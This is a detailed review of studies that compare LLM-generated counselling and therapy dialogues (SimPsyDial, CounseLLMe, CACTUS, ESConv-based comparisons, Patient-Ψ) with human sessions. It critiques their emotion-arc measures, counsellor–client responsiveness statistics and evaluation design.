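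The counsellors picked SimPsyBot's reply 1,570 times out of 2,534, or 62% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Qiu and Lan also calculated Elo ratings, a chess system in which the winner takes points from the loser, and more points for beating a stronger opponent. SimPsyBot scored 1,872, PsyChat 1,356, MeChat 1,353, SoulChat 1,222 and CPsyCounX 1,114. On the usual chess scale, SimPsyBot's 516-point lead over PsyChat implies winning about 95% of the time, but the share of replies chosen is a better guide to how strong the preference was.

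Counsellors preferred SimPsyBot, which was trained on simulated dialogues, to PsyChat, which was trained on real sessions. This is a success for the simulated data, but the test favoured SimPsyBot. Its training dialogues and the test both used GPT-4 clients based on PsyQA posts, whereas PsyChat had learned from real clients, who write differently. Qiu and Lan cite ClientCAST, which also uses simulated clients to assess LLM therapists, but testing a model on clients from the same simulator that produced its training data gives little evidence of how it would do with people.

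The shared conversation also favours the model that wins most often. Qiu and Lan sensibly gave all three models the same history at each turn so that their replies would be comparable. However, the model that wins most often writes most of that history, so the other two increasingly have to continue a conversation in another model's style.

The models also differed in how they were fine-tuned. Qiu and Lan adjusted all of SimPsyBot's weights, whereas PsyChat was made with low-rank adaptation, which takes less computation because it trains only a small set of additional weights. A fair comparison of simulated and real data would require fine-tuning the same base model in the same way on equal amounts of each, then having people play the clients. Even then, asking people to pick the best next reply wouldn't show whether a whole session helped. Qiu and Lan don't recommend using simulated counsellors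 in place of treatment without professional supervision, and they warn that a model trained on synthetic sessions may pick up bad advice from them.

DeepSeek-V2-Chat also judged the comparison. It chose SimPsyBot even more often than the counsellors did, 73% of the time for the version built on DeepSeek's own base model and 69% for the other. It ranked CPsyCounX second, while the counsellors ranked it last. The counsellors put PsyChat, the only model trained on real sessions, second, but the LLM judge ranked it fourth.

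The revised paper has a different human test, in which three counsellors judged 291 dialogues, and it measures how well LLM judges agree with them. Choosing between two options, the best LLM judge agreed with the counsellors 64.4% of the time. Guessing would achieve about 50%, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.29, assuming each option was equally likely to win. An LLM judge with that level of agreement may still detect when one counselling model is much better than another, but it is a poor substitute for counsellors when the models are similar in quality.

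## The emotional course of generated therapy sessions: CounseLLMe and RealCBT

Qiu and Lan's scores describe each SimPsyDial session as a whole, so they can't show how a client's feelings change from the first message to the last. Two studies from 2025 tried to trace that change by counting emotional words, and both took their human conversations from public videos.

### CounseLLMe

*Introducing CounseLLMe* (De Duro, Improta and Stella, 2025) released 400 simulated sessions about depression, each with ten messages from a counsellor and ten from a client. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku wrote 200 in English, each playing the client in half of them. Haiku and LLaMAntino, an Italian adaptation of Meta's Llama 2, wrote 200 more in Italian. All three models have long been superseded.

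A psychotherapist helped with the prompts. The client model had to invent a recent event that had caused its depression, and to describe its symptoms vaguely and colloquially. The counsellor model had to cover a list of topics, such as sleep and appetite, and to ask increasingly specific questions. Because the models tended to stop following their instructions, a program repeated a short version of them before the eighth exchange.

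For comparison, De Duro and colleagues used 24 cognitive behavioural sessions with depressed clients from HOPE, a dataset of transcripts from 212 counselling videos on YouTube (Malhotra, Waheed and colleagues, 2021, *Speaker and Time-aware Joint Contextual Learning for Dialogue-act Classification in Counselling Conversations*). They cut each session into ten equal parts to line up with the ten simulated exchanges.

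They measured emotion with a lexicon that links words to eight emotions, including trust, sadness and anger. A message counts as expressing trust if it has significantly more trust words than a random draw from the lexicon would give (z > 1.96, where z is the number of standard deviations above chance). The same software also builds a network of words, linking those that are synonyms or are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. The words linked to "feel", for example, show which emotions come up when people talk about how they feel.

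The English simulations matched the human sessions in several ways. About 20% of simulated messages expressed trust, compared with 24% of human passages, and counsellors in both sets favoured words expressing trust, joy and anticipation. In the word networks, "I" had more links than "you" for clients, and the reverse held for counsellors. This last match is not very impressive, since almost any conversation in which one person asks about another's troubles would produce it.

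The clearest gap was in anger. About one in ten human client passages from the middle of a session expressed it, while the simulated English clients almost never did. This is consistent with other simulations, in which clients were also agreeable. But with 24 sessions, one in ten is only two or three sessions at each step, so a few irritable clients could account for the whole difference.

The length of a message also affects whether it counts as emotional. Suppose a fifth of the words in the lexicon express trust. A message with 20 emotional words, 7 of them for trust, has a z of about 1.7 and doesn't count. One with 40 emotional words, 14 of them for trust, has the same proportion but a z of about 2.4, so it does. The models were wordy even when told to be brief, and the human passages varied in length, so it is hard to know how much of the agreement on trust is real.

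De Duro and colleagues also looked for absolutist words, such as "always" and "never", which depressed people tend to use more. According to the abstract, the simulations reproduced this pattern. But when the researchers tested whether such words lay closer to "depression" in the network than other words did, they found no sign of it in the human clients (p = 0.47), so the reference corpus had no pattern for the models to match.

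The Italian sessions were worse. In the speech of Haiku's Italian clients, "tu" (you) had more than twice as many links as "io" (I), and the researchers found on reading the dialogues that the two models sometimes swapped roles. This is a failure even without a reference corpus for comparison. The finer emotional comparisons are less secure, because the study had no Italian human sessions and compared the Italian dialogues with English ones.

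### The script behind CACTUS

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, used a finer measure of emotion and more human sessions. They compared RealCBT, 76 sessions they collected from YouTube and Vimeo, with sessions from CACTUS, a set of about 31,600 generated dialogues. Both cover cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a counsellor helps a client notice unhelpful thoughts, test them and replace them with more realistic ones.

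*Cactus* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gave the model much more guidance than a bare role prompt does. Its personas came from an existing dataset, which paired each one with a negative thought and a more balanced version of that thought. From these, GPT-3.5 wrote an intake form, the background questionnaire that a client completes before therapy. It then chose CBT techniques that could lead from the negative thought to the balanced one, and wrote a plan for the session. Each client also had a positive, neutral or negative attitude, with matching behaviour such as sarcasm or asking for clarification. GPT-4o then wrote both sides of the conversation in a single pass.

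The attitudes were meant to stop simulated clients from agreeing to everything and using terms like "labeling" for their own thinking errors, as Lee and colleagues had seen in earlier trials. The plan was meant to stop the counsellor from giving the client the balanced thought as advice. It also fixed the techniques in advance, whereas real counsellors adapt their approach to what the client says.

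Lee and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 score the dialogues on six counselling skills and discarded those that averaged below 5 out of 6. This makes sense for training data, but it removes the clumsy sessions that any collection of real therapy would include. Comparing RealCBT with CACTUS therefore means comparing videos with planned, filtered scripts, which provides little evidence of what GPT-4o would write if it were only told to play a client.

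Lee and colleagues also checked emotional realism while testing a counselling model trained on CACTUS. GPT-4o estimated how simulated clients felt after a session, using a standard questionnaire that scores positive and negative emotion from 10 to 50 each. The averages were 28.4 for positive emotion and 22.5 for negative, compared with human averages of 33.3 and 17.4. Lee and colleagues say these "align closely", but the gaps are too large to call close, at about 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores.

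### How to measure an emotional arc

Wang and colleagues used Mohammad's (2025) *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, which scores about 55,000 English words and phrases from −1 to 1 on three scales. Valence is how pleasant a word is, arousal is how active or agitated it is, and dominance is how much power or control it suggests. "Banquet" has higher valence than "funeral", "nervous" has higher arousal than "lazy", and "fight" has higher dominance than "delicate". About eight people rated each word, and their average ratings are very reliable.

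A program slides a ten-word window along the transcript, one word at a time, and averages the scores inside it. These averages form the emotional arc. For example, in the sentence "I was calm at home but the exam made me panic", the arousal scores might be −0.8 for "calm", −0.4 for "home", 0.3 for "exam" and 0.9 for "panic", with no scores for the other words. The first window runs from "I" to "me" and has an average of −0.3. The second runs from "was" to "panic" and has an average of 0.

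Variability is the standard deviation of the arc. The other measures concern excursions, when the arc leaves the speaker's usual range. Suppose a client's arousal normally stays between −0.2 and 0, and successive windows score −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The peak is 0.3 above the usual range. The arc takes two steps to reach it and three to return:

rise rate = 0.3 / 2 = 0.15

recovery rate = 0.3 / 3 = 0.10

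Wang and colleagues treat the rise rate as a sign of how strongly a speaker reacts, and the recovery rate as a sign of how well the speaker regulates emotion. These interpretations are generous, because a typical excursion in both sets of sessions lasted about four steps, which is less than a sentence.

The window is also very short. *Emotion Granularity from Text*, a 2024 paper on emotional language and mental health, cites a test in which arcs from word lists followed the true emotional course closely when each window covered at least 100 texts. In a ten-word window, a single "panic" can move the arc by 0.3, as in the example. Averaging over a whole session smooths much of this noise, but the rise and recovery rates depend on the individual jumps.

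### Flatter counsellors and mixed results for clients

Wang and colleagues used the 58 RealCBT sessions about anxiety, low self-esteem and relationships, the three most common problems. They drew ten separate samples from CACTUS with the same mix of problems and compared each with the real sessions. The table gives some of the averages.

| | Real counsellors | Generated counsellors | Real clients | Generated clients |
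|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average valence | 0.230 | 0.307 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Average arousal | −0.080 | −0.024 | −0.101 | −0.026 |
| Variability of valence | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.131 | 0.152 |
| Variability of arousal | 0.115 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.101 |
| Rise rate of valence | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| Recovery rate of valence | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

Generated counsellors used more pleasant words than real counsellors and varied less in the arousal and valence of their language. The differences in variability were significant in all ten samples, with effect sizes of r = 0.41 for arousal and 0.42 for valence. This r comes from a test that ranks all the sessions together. An r of 0.41 means that if one picked a real and a generated session at random, the real counsellor would vary more in arousal about 74% of the time.

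For whole dialogues, with both speakers combined, the paper reports a much larger effect on the variability of arousal, r = 0.84. The direction is believable, but the size may be a mistake. With 58 sessions on each side, the usual formula can't give more than about 0.86, so 0.84 would mean that nearly every real session varied more than nearly every generated one. Yet the averages are 0.116 and 0.104, a smaller gap than the one between counsellors, which gave an r of only 0.41. Combining the speakers gives longer texts and less noise, but probably not enough to double the effect.

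Real clients varied more in arousal than generated clients, but the difference was significant in only six of the ten samples. Generated clients varied more in valence, though this was significant in just one. These client results don't fit the paper's summary that real sessions are more emotionally variable. Generated clients' valence also recovered faster in all ten samples (r = 0.40) and rose faster in six (r = 0.20).

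Wang and colleagues interpret the faster recovery as stronger emotional regulation. A simpler explanation is that the generated clients had larger swings in valence. If two swings last equally long, the one that peaks further from the client's usual range has the higher recovery rate. The generated clients' peaks were about 14% further from their usual range, which accounts for much of the 21% difference in recovery rate.

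Assigned attitudes may also have affected the clients' results. About 93% of the real clients in the comparison had a positive attitude to the session, whereas clients in CACTUS are split fairly evenly between positive, neutral and negative attitudes. Wang and colleagues matched the samples on the client's problem but not on attitude, so they were partly comparing willing clients with reluctant ones.

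The paper's text also confuses valence and dominance in places, so its findings on arousal are more reliable. For instance, it reports a significant difference in clients' average valence in nine of the ten samples, although the two averages are the same to three decimal places.

### Arcs that resemble one another

The most informative result is about the shape of the arcs. Following *The Emotion Dynamics of Literary Novels* (2024), Wang and colleagues divided each arc into equal stretches of time so they could compare sessions of different lengths, then calculated the correlation between pairs of sessions. A high correlation means two speakers' emotions rose and fell at about the same points.

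The average correlation in client valence was 0.014 between a real and a generated session, and 0.015 between two real sessions. Real clients don't share a common emotional course, so even a perfect simulator would score about zero on this measure. The low score therefore does not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that generated clients fail to follow the emotional course of real ones.

Pairs of generated clients had an average correlation of 0.215, and were more alike than real clients. Generated counsellors were also more alike, at 0.137 compared with 0.004 for real ones. The paper calls the clients' correlation limited consistency and a sign that the model lacks a coherent grasp of emotion, but it is better evidence that the generated clients are too similar. A correlation of 0.2 is still weak, so the 31,600 CACTUS sessions don't all follow the same course, though they do seem to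 lean towards a common one. Their shared plan of finding a negative thought and replacing it with a better one would be enough to cause this, whatever model wrote the dialogue.

### Videos, speech and word lists

RealCBT may not be real therapy. Wang and colleagues chose videos labelled as CBT from channels that looked credible, but their search terms included "CBT role play" and "CBT case study". The sessions average 16 minutes, while Lee and colleagues put a typical counselling session at 30 to 60 minutes. Counsellors also speak 57% of the words, whereas clients wrote 57% of the words in Qiu and Lan's real text sessions. These features would fit videos made to demonstrate the counsellor's technique. If so, the study is partly comparing model-generated clients with clients played by actors.

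The human sessions in both studies are also transcribed speech, while the generated ones are written text. When people talk, they repeat themselves, break off and often say "like" and "okay", words that a lexicon can score as if they expressed a feeling. Some of the difference between the human and generated sessions may therefore come from comparing speech with writing.

Word lists also ignore context. The "happy" in "I'm not happy" still counts as a happy word, and a counsellor who asks "were you scared?" is scored as expressing fear. Mohammad's raters judged each word in its most common sense, without seeing it in a sentence. Ignoring context matters more in counselling than in most conversation because one speaker spends much of the time naming the other's feelings.

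*Empath* (2026) avoids several of these problems by comparing only written conversations. It used real chats about grief from a crisis text line and simulated versions from single-pass and two-agent set-ups. Distress fell substantially in both the real and simulated chats. In the real ones, it fell through many small changes, including repeated moves from hopelessness towards hope. In the simulated ones, it either stayed high for longer or changed more abruptly, depending on the set-up. Simulated texters were also more likely than real ones to remain in a negative state from one message to the next, which is hard to reconcile with the quick recoveries in CACTUS. Neither study shows whether the changes were responses to what the counsellor had just said, which Gong and colleagues tested turn by turn.

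## Does the client respond to the counsellor? A comparison of ten counselling datasets

Gong and colleagues compared ten counselling datasets to test whether a client's feelings depend on what the counsellor does or just follow a schedule. In human chats, the supporter's actions help predict how the client will feel next, but only slightly. In most of the synthetic dialogues they help even less, and more detailed prompts did little to change this. Some synthetic dialogues score as high as human ones, but for reasons unrelated to whether the client is responding to the counsellor.

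### The ten datasets

The human reference is ESConv, the collection of 1,300 peer-support chats described in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training, which taught eight support strategies, such as asking a question or offering reassurance. Supporters had to pick a strategy before writing each message. The clients were also crowd workers, and in about three-quarters of the chats they discussed a current problem. On average, they rated the intensity of their emotion at 4.0 out of 5 before the chat and 2.1 after.

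This improvement results partly from selection. Liu and colleagues normally kept a chat only if the client's rating had fallen by at least one point, though they kept some others after checking them by hand. ESConv therefore overrepresents successful chats. Its chats are also peer support rather than therapy.

Two datasets are partly real. People performed the AnnoMI conversations for training videos. In PsyDial, only the counsellors' messages come from people. GPT-4o filled in the client messages and had access to what the counsellor would say later.

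Four of the synthetic datasets were already public. In SimPsyDial, two separate models talk to each other. CACTUS was written by a single model following a plan, and Gong and colleagues used a sample of 2,173 of its dialogues. In PsychEval, GPT-5 wrote 2,798 sessions based on published Chinese case reports, with instructions to include uneven emotions, some resistance and changes of topic. PsyChain's 1,047 dialogues come from a chain of cooperating models.

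Gong and colleagues generated the last three sets, a total of 2,050 dialogues, using GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first generated 660 dialogues with no constraints on topic or length. They generated another 1,200 in a single pass each, with a requested length, and 190 with a two-agent set-up that paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-4o. The prompts describe a person in crisis who is texting a support service, so these dialogues imitate a different kind of help from that in ESConv.

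### Turning messages into numbers

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read each client message and chose one of 38 emotions for it. Each emotion has a fixed valence, taken from an earlier edition of the word lexicon that Wang and colleagues used and here running from 0 to 1. The client's distress is then:

distress = 1 − valence

"Hopeless" has a valence of 0.06, so its distress score is 0.94. "Neutral" has a distress score of 0.53, and "hopeful" has one of 0.05. If Dana, the nursing student, sounds hopeless in one message and neutral in the next, her distress score falls by 0.41.

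The method does not account for how strong an emotion is. "Fear" always scores 0.96 and "sadness" 0.78, so a client who is slightly afraid of a job interview counts as more distressed than one who is grieving. This could affect the comparison, because fear is the second most common emotion among the synthetic clients but is not in the top five for ESConv.

To check the labels, Gong and colleagues had three models label the same 705 client messages from ESConv. Each pair of models chose the same emotion 65 to 70% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.62 to 0.68), and their distress scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.85. That is good agreement for 38 options, but the models may share the same mistakes.

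*Empath*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, shows how much the labelling method can affect the results. In a preliminary test, a small Llama model labelled real crisis chats one message at a time, and by its labels 37.6% of the chats ended positive. When the model could also see the preceding messages, the figure was 63.7%. Gong and colleagues used one labelling method for all ten datasets, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than any single percentage.

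Each counsellor turn received one of the eight ESConv strategy labels, although *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) reports that 17.7% of supporter turns in ESConv use two or more strategies. The labels also differ somewhat from those the supporters chose for their own turns. Reflection of the client's feelings makes up 3.4% of ESConv turns according to Gong and colleagues, but 7.8% in the original annotations, which cover a slightly smaller version of the dataset.

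GPT-5.4 mini translated the Chinese dialogues, including those in SimPsyDial, PsychEval and PsyDial, into English before labelling. The translation may have reduced some emotional differences.

### How distress changes

In the table, the change rate is how often a client's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) differs from one message to the next. Variety is the average distance between the distress curves of two dialogues in the same dataset. The bottom two rows are the datasets that Gong and colleagues generated with controlled settings.

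| | Begin negative | End positive | Change rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 95.2% | 67.3% | 0.39 | 1.08 |
| AnnoMI | 63.8% | 27.7% | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| PsyDial | 83.6% | 56.9% | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| SimPsyDial | 92.4% | 84.2% | 0.33 | 1.01 |
| CACTUS | 95.3% | 78.2% | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| PsychEval | 73.3% | 48.0% | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| PsyChain | 96.8% | 88.2% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Single-pass | 98.3% | 60.8% | 0.24 | 0.81 |
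| Two-agent | 97.4% | 19.5% | 0.12 | 0.73 |

The endings seem to depend mainly on the prompts. SimPsyDial and the controlled two-agent set both use separate models for the two speakers, but 84.2% of SimPsyDial dialogues end positive, compared with 19.5% in the controlled set. SimPsyDial's counsellor has to ask the client to summarise what has improved. In the controlled set, the client model receives twelve rules at every turn, including to be sceptical of suggestions and to stay with the emotion when it voices a fear. None of the rules describes feeling better. The client's sentiment never changes in 43.7% of these dialogues, compared with 0.8% of ESConv chats.

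Of the 2,478 real crisis chats in *Empath*, 70.9% ended positive, close to the figure for ESConv, so the crisis setting doesn't explain the unresolved distress in two-agent dialogues. The paper attributes some of it to the way the program ended those dialogues, which could cut off a conversation before the client recovered.

In PsychEval, too, the model followed its prompt, which included instructions to give clients uneven emotions. Its clients change sentiment more often than those in any other dataset, including the human ones. A developer who added such instructions because simulated clients were too steady could make them too erratic.

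Timing is harder to compare because the dialogues differ so much in length. The median first switch from negative to positive comes at turn 6 in ESConv, where chats average 30 messages, and at turn 16 in the single-pass set, where dialogues average 87. Relative to length, these are about the same point, and so is SimPsyDial's first switch at turn 5. Gong and colleagues nevertheless take the higher turn number in the single-pass dialogues as a sign that recovery comes late in them.

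A better measure is recovery onset, the point at which a client's distress first falls to 0.33 or below, expressed as a fraction of the conversation. In ESConv it averages 0.56. About half of the total fall in distress happens in the last fifth of the conversation. After onset, clients are in a recovered state for only about half of their remaining messages, so even when support succeeds, recovery isn't steady.

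The researchers also sorted the distress curves into five shapes. In ESConv, the most common are early resolution (30% of chats) and late recovery (27%), while 12% of chats stay at high distress. In the two-agent set, 78% stay at high distress. In PsyChain, distress declines steadily from a high level in 57% of dialogues. SimPsyDial comes closest to the human spread, perhaps because its clients are based on 1,000 different people's posts.

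Sessions performed by people can also lack variety. In AnnoMI, 64% of them show moderate distress throughout. The videos demonstrate motivational interviewing, which focuses on willingness to change a habit, and many of the clients aren't very upset to begin with.

### What counsellors do

Synthetic counsellors rely heavily on a few strategies. In the two-agent set, affirmation and suggestions make up 86% of the counsellor's turns. Suggestions alone account for 38%, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid advice early on. In PsychEval, questions and suggestions make up 94%.

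The paper gives two figures for how many turns in the human dialogues (ESConv) use the two most common strategies. Its full breakdown of strategies gives 43.8%, while its summary of the later prompt experiment gives 34.6%. The correct figure is probably 43.8%, because 34.6% is almost exactly the combined share of affirmation and suggestions in ESConv, and those are the two most common strategies in the generated dialogues but not in the human ones.

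ESConv may also be unusually varied for human support, since its supporters had just learned eight strategies and had to choose from a list each time. On the real crisis line in *Empath*, affirmation and questions together make up 61.7% of the volunteers' turns. The figure for CACTUS is 59%, so by this measure it is about as varied as the crisis line. The two-agent counsellors still seem to use a narrow range of strategies, and they give suggestions about three times as often as the crisis volunteers.

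Changes in the client's distress after each strategy are more relevant to whether the client is responding. In ESConv, distress fell after 45% of affirmations and 30% of questions, a gap of 15 percentage points. In the two-agent set, it fell after 37% of affirmations and 33% of questions, a gap of 4 points. The gaps in SimPsyDial and the single-pass set were 4 and 5 points. The counsellor's choice between affirming and questioning therefore made less difference to the simulated clients than to the clients in ESConv.

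A fall in distress is only one good response to a counsellor, and sometimes another is better. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,573 real therapy sessions with 37 clients. After therapists showed more empathy or explored a problem further, clients expressed slightly more sadness, anxiety and fear, and revealed more about themselves. The effects were 0.12 standard deviations for empathy and 0.08 for exploration. A simulated client who feels better after every kind remark would be a poor imitation of these clients, so any measure of responsiveness has to count both rises and falls in distress.

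### Measuring the link between speakers

Gong and colleagues used a measure that does this, called conditional mutual information. It measures how much the counsellor's move helps predict the client's next state, beyond what we could already predict from the client's present state. The measure accounts for the present state because a client who is desperate now will probably still be desperate in the next message, whatever the counsellor does.

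The following invented counts cover 200 exchanges. To keep the example small, there are only two client states and two counsellor moves.

| Client now | Counsellor's move | Next: high distress | Next: lower distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| High distress | Question | 40 | 10 |
| High distress | Affirmation | 20 | 30 |
| Lower distress | Question | 10 | 40 |
| Lower distress | Affirmation | 10 | 40 |

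Distress stays high in 60 of the 100 exchanges in which the client is at high distress, so without knowing the counsellor's move we would put the chance of it staying high at 60%. The uncertainty in a 60–40 split is 0.97 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If we know the counsellor asked a question, the chance is 80% and the uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits. If we know the move was an affirmation, the chance is 40% and the uncertainty is again 0.97 bits. The average of the two is about 0.85 bits, so knowing the move removes about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

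When the client is at lower distress, the chances are the same after both moves, so knowing the move removes nothing. Each state accounts for half of the exchanges, and the overall figure is:

0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.06 bits

In general, the measure is:

I(move; next | now) = Σ p(now, move, next) × log₂ [p(next | now, move) / p(next | now)]

The sum covers every combination of present state, move and next state. Gong and colleagues used three levels of distress and all eight strategies. They repeated the calculation with the counsellor's emotion label in place of the strategy.

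The raw figure is too high, since chance alone makes some moves look informative. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the counsellor's labels many times among exchanges with the same present state, which breaks any real link, and recalculated the measure after each shuffle. They then subtracted the average of these results from the raw figure.

### Removing the shared schedule

A link can survive this first correction even if the client ignores everything the counsellor writes. Suppose a script has the counsellor ask questions in the first half and make suggestions in the second, and has the client cheer up in the second half whatever the counsellor says. Suggestions will then predict good moods, but the counts alone can't show that replacing them with questions would make no difference to this client.

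Gong and colleagues therefore ran a stricter shuffle, in which a counsellor's label could only change places with another from the same fifth of a conversation. Late suggestions stay late, so the shuffled data still contain the link that comes from the schedule. Subtracting the shuffled average removes it. What remains is the information in the counsellor's choice of move at a given stage. These are the results:

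| | Who produces the client's reply | Strategy link (bits) | Emotion link (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | A person | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI | A person, performing | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| PsyDial | A model that can see later counsellor turns | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| CACTUS | The same model as the counsellor | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval | The same model as the counsellor | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| SimPsyDial | A separate model | 0.016 | 0.004 |
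| PsyChain | A chain of models | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Single-pass | The same model as the counsellor | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Two-agent | A separate model | 0.004 | 0.002 |

All of the synthetic datasets have a significantly weaker emotion link than ESConv, and all except CACTUS and PsychEval have a significantly weaker strategy link. Both links are weak in the human data too, where knowing the supporter's strategy removes only 0.039 bits of uncertainty about which of three states comes next, out of a possible 1.58. At least as these labels capture it, a client's next message depends mostly on other factors.

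CACTUS matches human conversations on the strategy link, but its client can't really be responding to the counsellor. A single model wrote the whole dialogue from a plan, so it could choose the counsellor's suggestion to suit the improvement it was about to write for the client. Gong and colleagues give this explanation. PsyDial equals ESConv on the emotion link but has the same problem. Its client model could see the counsellor's later messages, and another model then adjusted the counsellor's wording to fit the new client. A high score is good evidence of responsiveness only if the client's next message was undecided when the counsellor wrote.

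Low scores can also mislead. The two-agent set has the weakest links in the table, but its clients hardly change. When a client is almost certain to stay at high distress, the counsellor's move can predict very little. These clients are unresponsive, but the low score mostly repeats what the change rate already showed. A low score also doesn't show that a model wrote the dialogue, since AnnoMI, with people on both sides, has a weaker strategy link than SimPsyDial.

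SimPsyDial is the most convincing case. Its two models take turns, its clients change sentiment nearly as often as people do, and their distress changes over a conversation in similarly varied ways. But its strategy link is only about 40% as strong as the human one, and its emotion link about 20%. Translation from Chinese could have weakened both, but PsyDial was translated in the same way and its emotion link is still as strong as ESConv's. SimPsyDial's simulated clients therefore probably respond less to their counsellor than people do.

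### Whether better instructions help

Gong and colleagues then tried to fix each problem by adding instructions to the single-pass prompt. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote 100 dialogues with the original prompt and 100 with the added instructions. To improve the timing of recovery, they told the model that the client should not recover simply because the conversation was progressing or nearing its end. To strengthen the link between speakers, they told it that the client's next emotional state should respond to the emotional quality of the counsellor's last message. They later repeated the experiment with three newer models. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the results without and with the added instructions.

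| | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery onset | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Share of recovery in the last fifth | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Ending positive | 53% → 58% | 70% → 71% | 64% → 71% | 44% → 51% | 67% |
| Strategy link (bits) | 0.007 → 0.013 | 0.010 → 0.009 | 0.009 → 0.012 | 0.011 → 0.008 | 0.039 |
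| Emotion link (bits) | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.005 → 0.002 | 0.009 → 0.008 | 0.019 |

With GPT-4o, the added instructions closed 40% of the gap in recovery onset but only about 19% of the gap in the strategy link. Gong and colleagues conclude that prompts can shape a conversation as a whole but can't make one turn depend on the previous one. The second claim is well supported, since neither link came close to the human level in any of the four models.

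The evidence for the first half is weaker. The later onset didn't appear in the newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol started close to the human figure and moved away from it, and the other two barely changed. GPT-4o's rise in positive endings, from 53 to 58 dialogues out of 100, could easily be due to chance. More encouragingly, the share of recovery in the last fifth moved towards the human figure in all four models. So did the mix of distress curves, after the researchers gave each client randomly chosen circumstances, such as few coping resources or a problem that one conversation couldn't solve.

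Before the added instructions, the newer models' dialogues resembled human ones less closely than GPT-4o's did. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human mix of curves was 0.08 for GPT-4o, 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.53 for GPT-6.1 Sol. In GPT-6.1 Sol's dialogues, 72% of the curves had the same shape. Clients in the newer models' dialogues also kept less of their progress. After onset, they were in a recovered state for 17 to 24% of their remaining messages, compared with 41% in GPT-4o's dialogues and 53% in human ones.

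The experiment was a hard test of the added instructions because the prompt still contained the message-by-message schedule, which conflicted with the instruction not to follow a predetermined emotional arc. The added instructions covered the counsellor's emotional tone but not the strategies, so there was no strong reason to expect the strategy link to improve. A single model also wrote both speakers, so there was no separate client to respond to the counsellor. A fairer test would give the same instructions to the client in a two-agent set-up with no schedule.

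Length probably makes the generated dialogues look less responsive than they are. In ESConv, distress fell by an average of 0.041 after each supporter turn, compared with 0.009 in GPT-4o's dialogues, with or without the added instructions. But the prompt asked for 60 to 80 messages, more than twice the length of an ESConv chat. A total fall of 0.6 would average 0.043 per reply over 14 replies, but 0.015 over 40. When the researchers asked for 120 to 150 messages instead of 60 to 80, the overall fall in distress hardly changed, so the average fall per turn must have been about half as large. Smaller changes per turn also leave less for the counsellor's move to predict. Comparing dialogues of equal length would show how much of the gap remains.

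Qi and Inaba raised quality scores by planning the dialogue acts in advance, but this probably wouldn't make the client more responsive. In dialogues expanded from SmileChat, a Chinese synthetic dataset, even a plan taken from an unrelated conversation raised the average score from 2.49 to 3.56. Any such plan also sets out the client's moves before the counsellor has written anything. The stricter shuffle was meant to remove this kind of shared schedule.

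A more promising approach is to design the client so that its behaviour depends on the counsellor's. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) presents a client that moves through several stages instead of relying on a profile alone. It revealed information more slowly than profile-based clients did. It also distinguished better counsellors from worse ones more clearly, which it could do only if its behaviour depended on what the counsellor did. These results come from simulation, though, and nobody has yet shown that this client reacts as people do.

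## Simulated clients with depression compared with human speakers

Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, both from 2024, simulate clients for counsellors in training. Both give the model more guidance than a plain role prompt, and counsellors who tried them found the resulting clients more realistic. But in later comparisons with human speakers, the simulated clients still talked too much, improved too quickly and were too similar to one another.

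### What the two systems add to a role prompt

*Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) bases each simulated client on a diagram that cognitive behavioural therapists use to work out how a person thinks. The diagram covers the person's history, their core beliefs, the rules that follow from those beliefs, and their coping strategies, as well as a situation and the thoughts, emotions and behaviour it sets off. For example, the diagram for a client named Dana might connect the belief "I'm a failure" to the rule "if people find out, they'll leave" and to her habit of ignoring her mother's calls. Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 of these diagrams, drawing on summaries of therapy transcripts. The prompt also specifies one of six conversational styles, such as reserved, upset or eager to please.

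Twenty experts talked to Patient-Ψ, the GPT-4 clients built this way, and to a plain GPT-4 client whose prompt contained only a general description of someone with depression or anxiety. Patient-Ψ's average score for realism was 1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour it over the plain client. One expert said that talking to the plain client was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". Patient-Ψ's advantage was larger for conversational style (1.3) than for unhelpful beliefs (0.6), so the style instruction may have mattered as much as the diagram. The study can't separate their effects, because the plain client had neither. The experts could also tell the systems apart, because only Patient-Ψ showed them the client's diagram afterwards.

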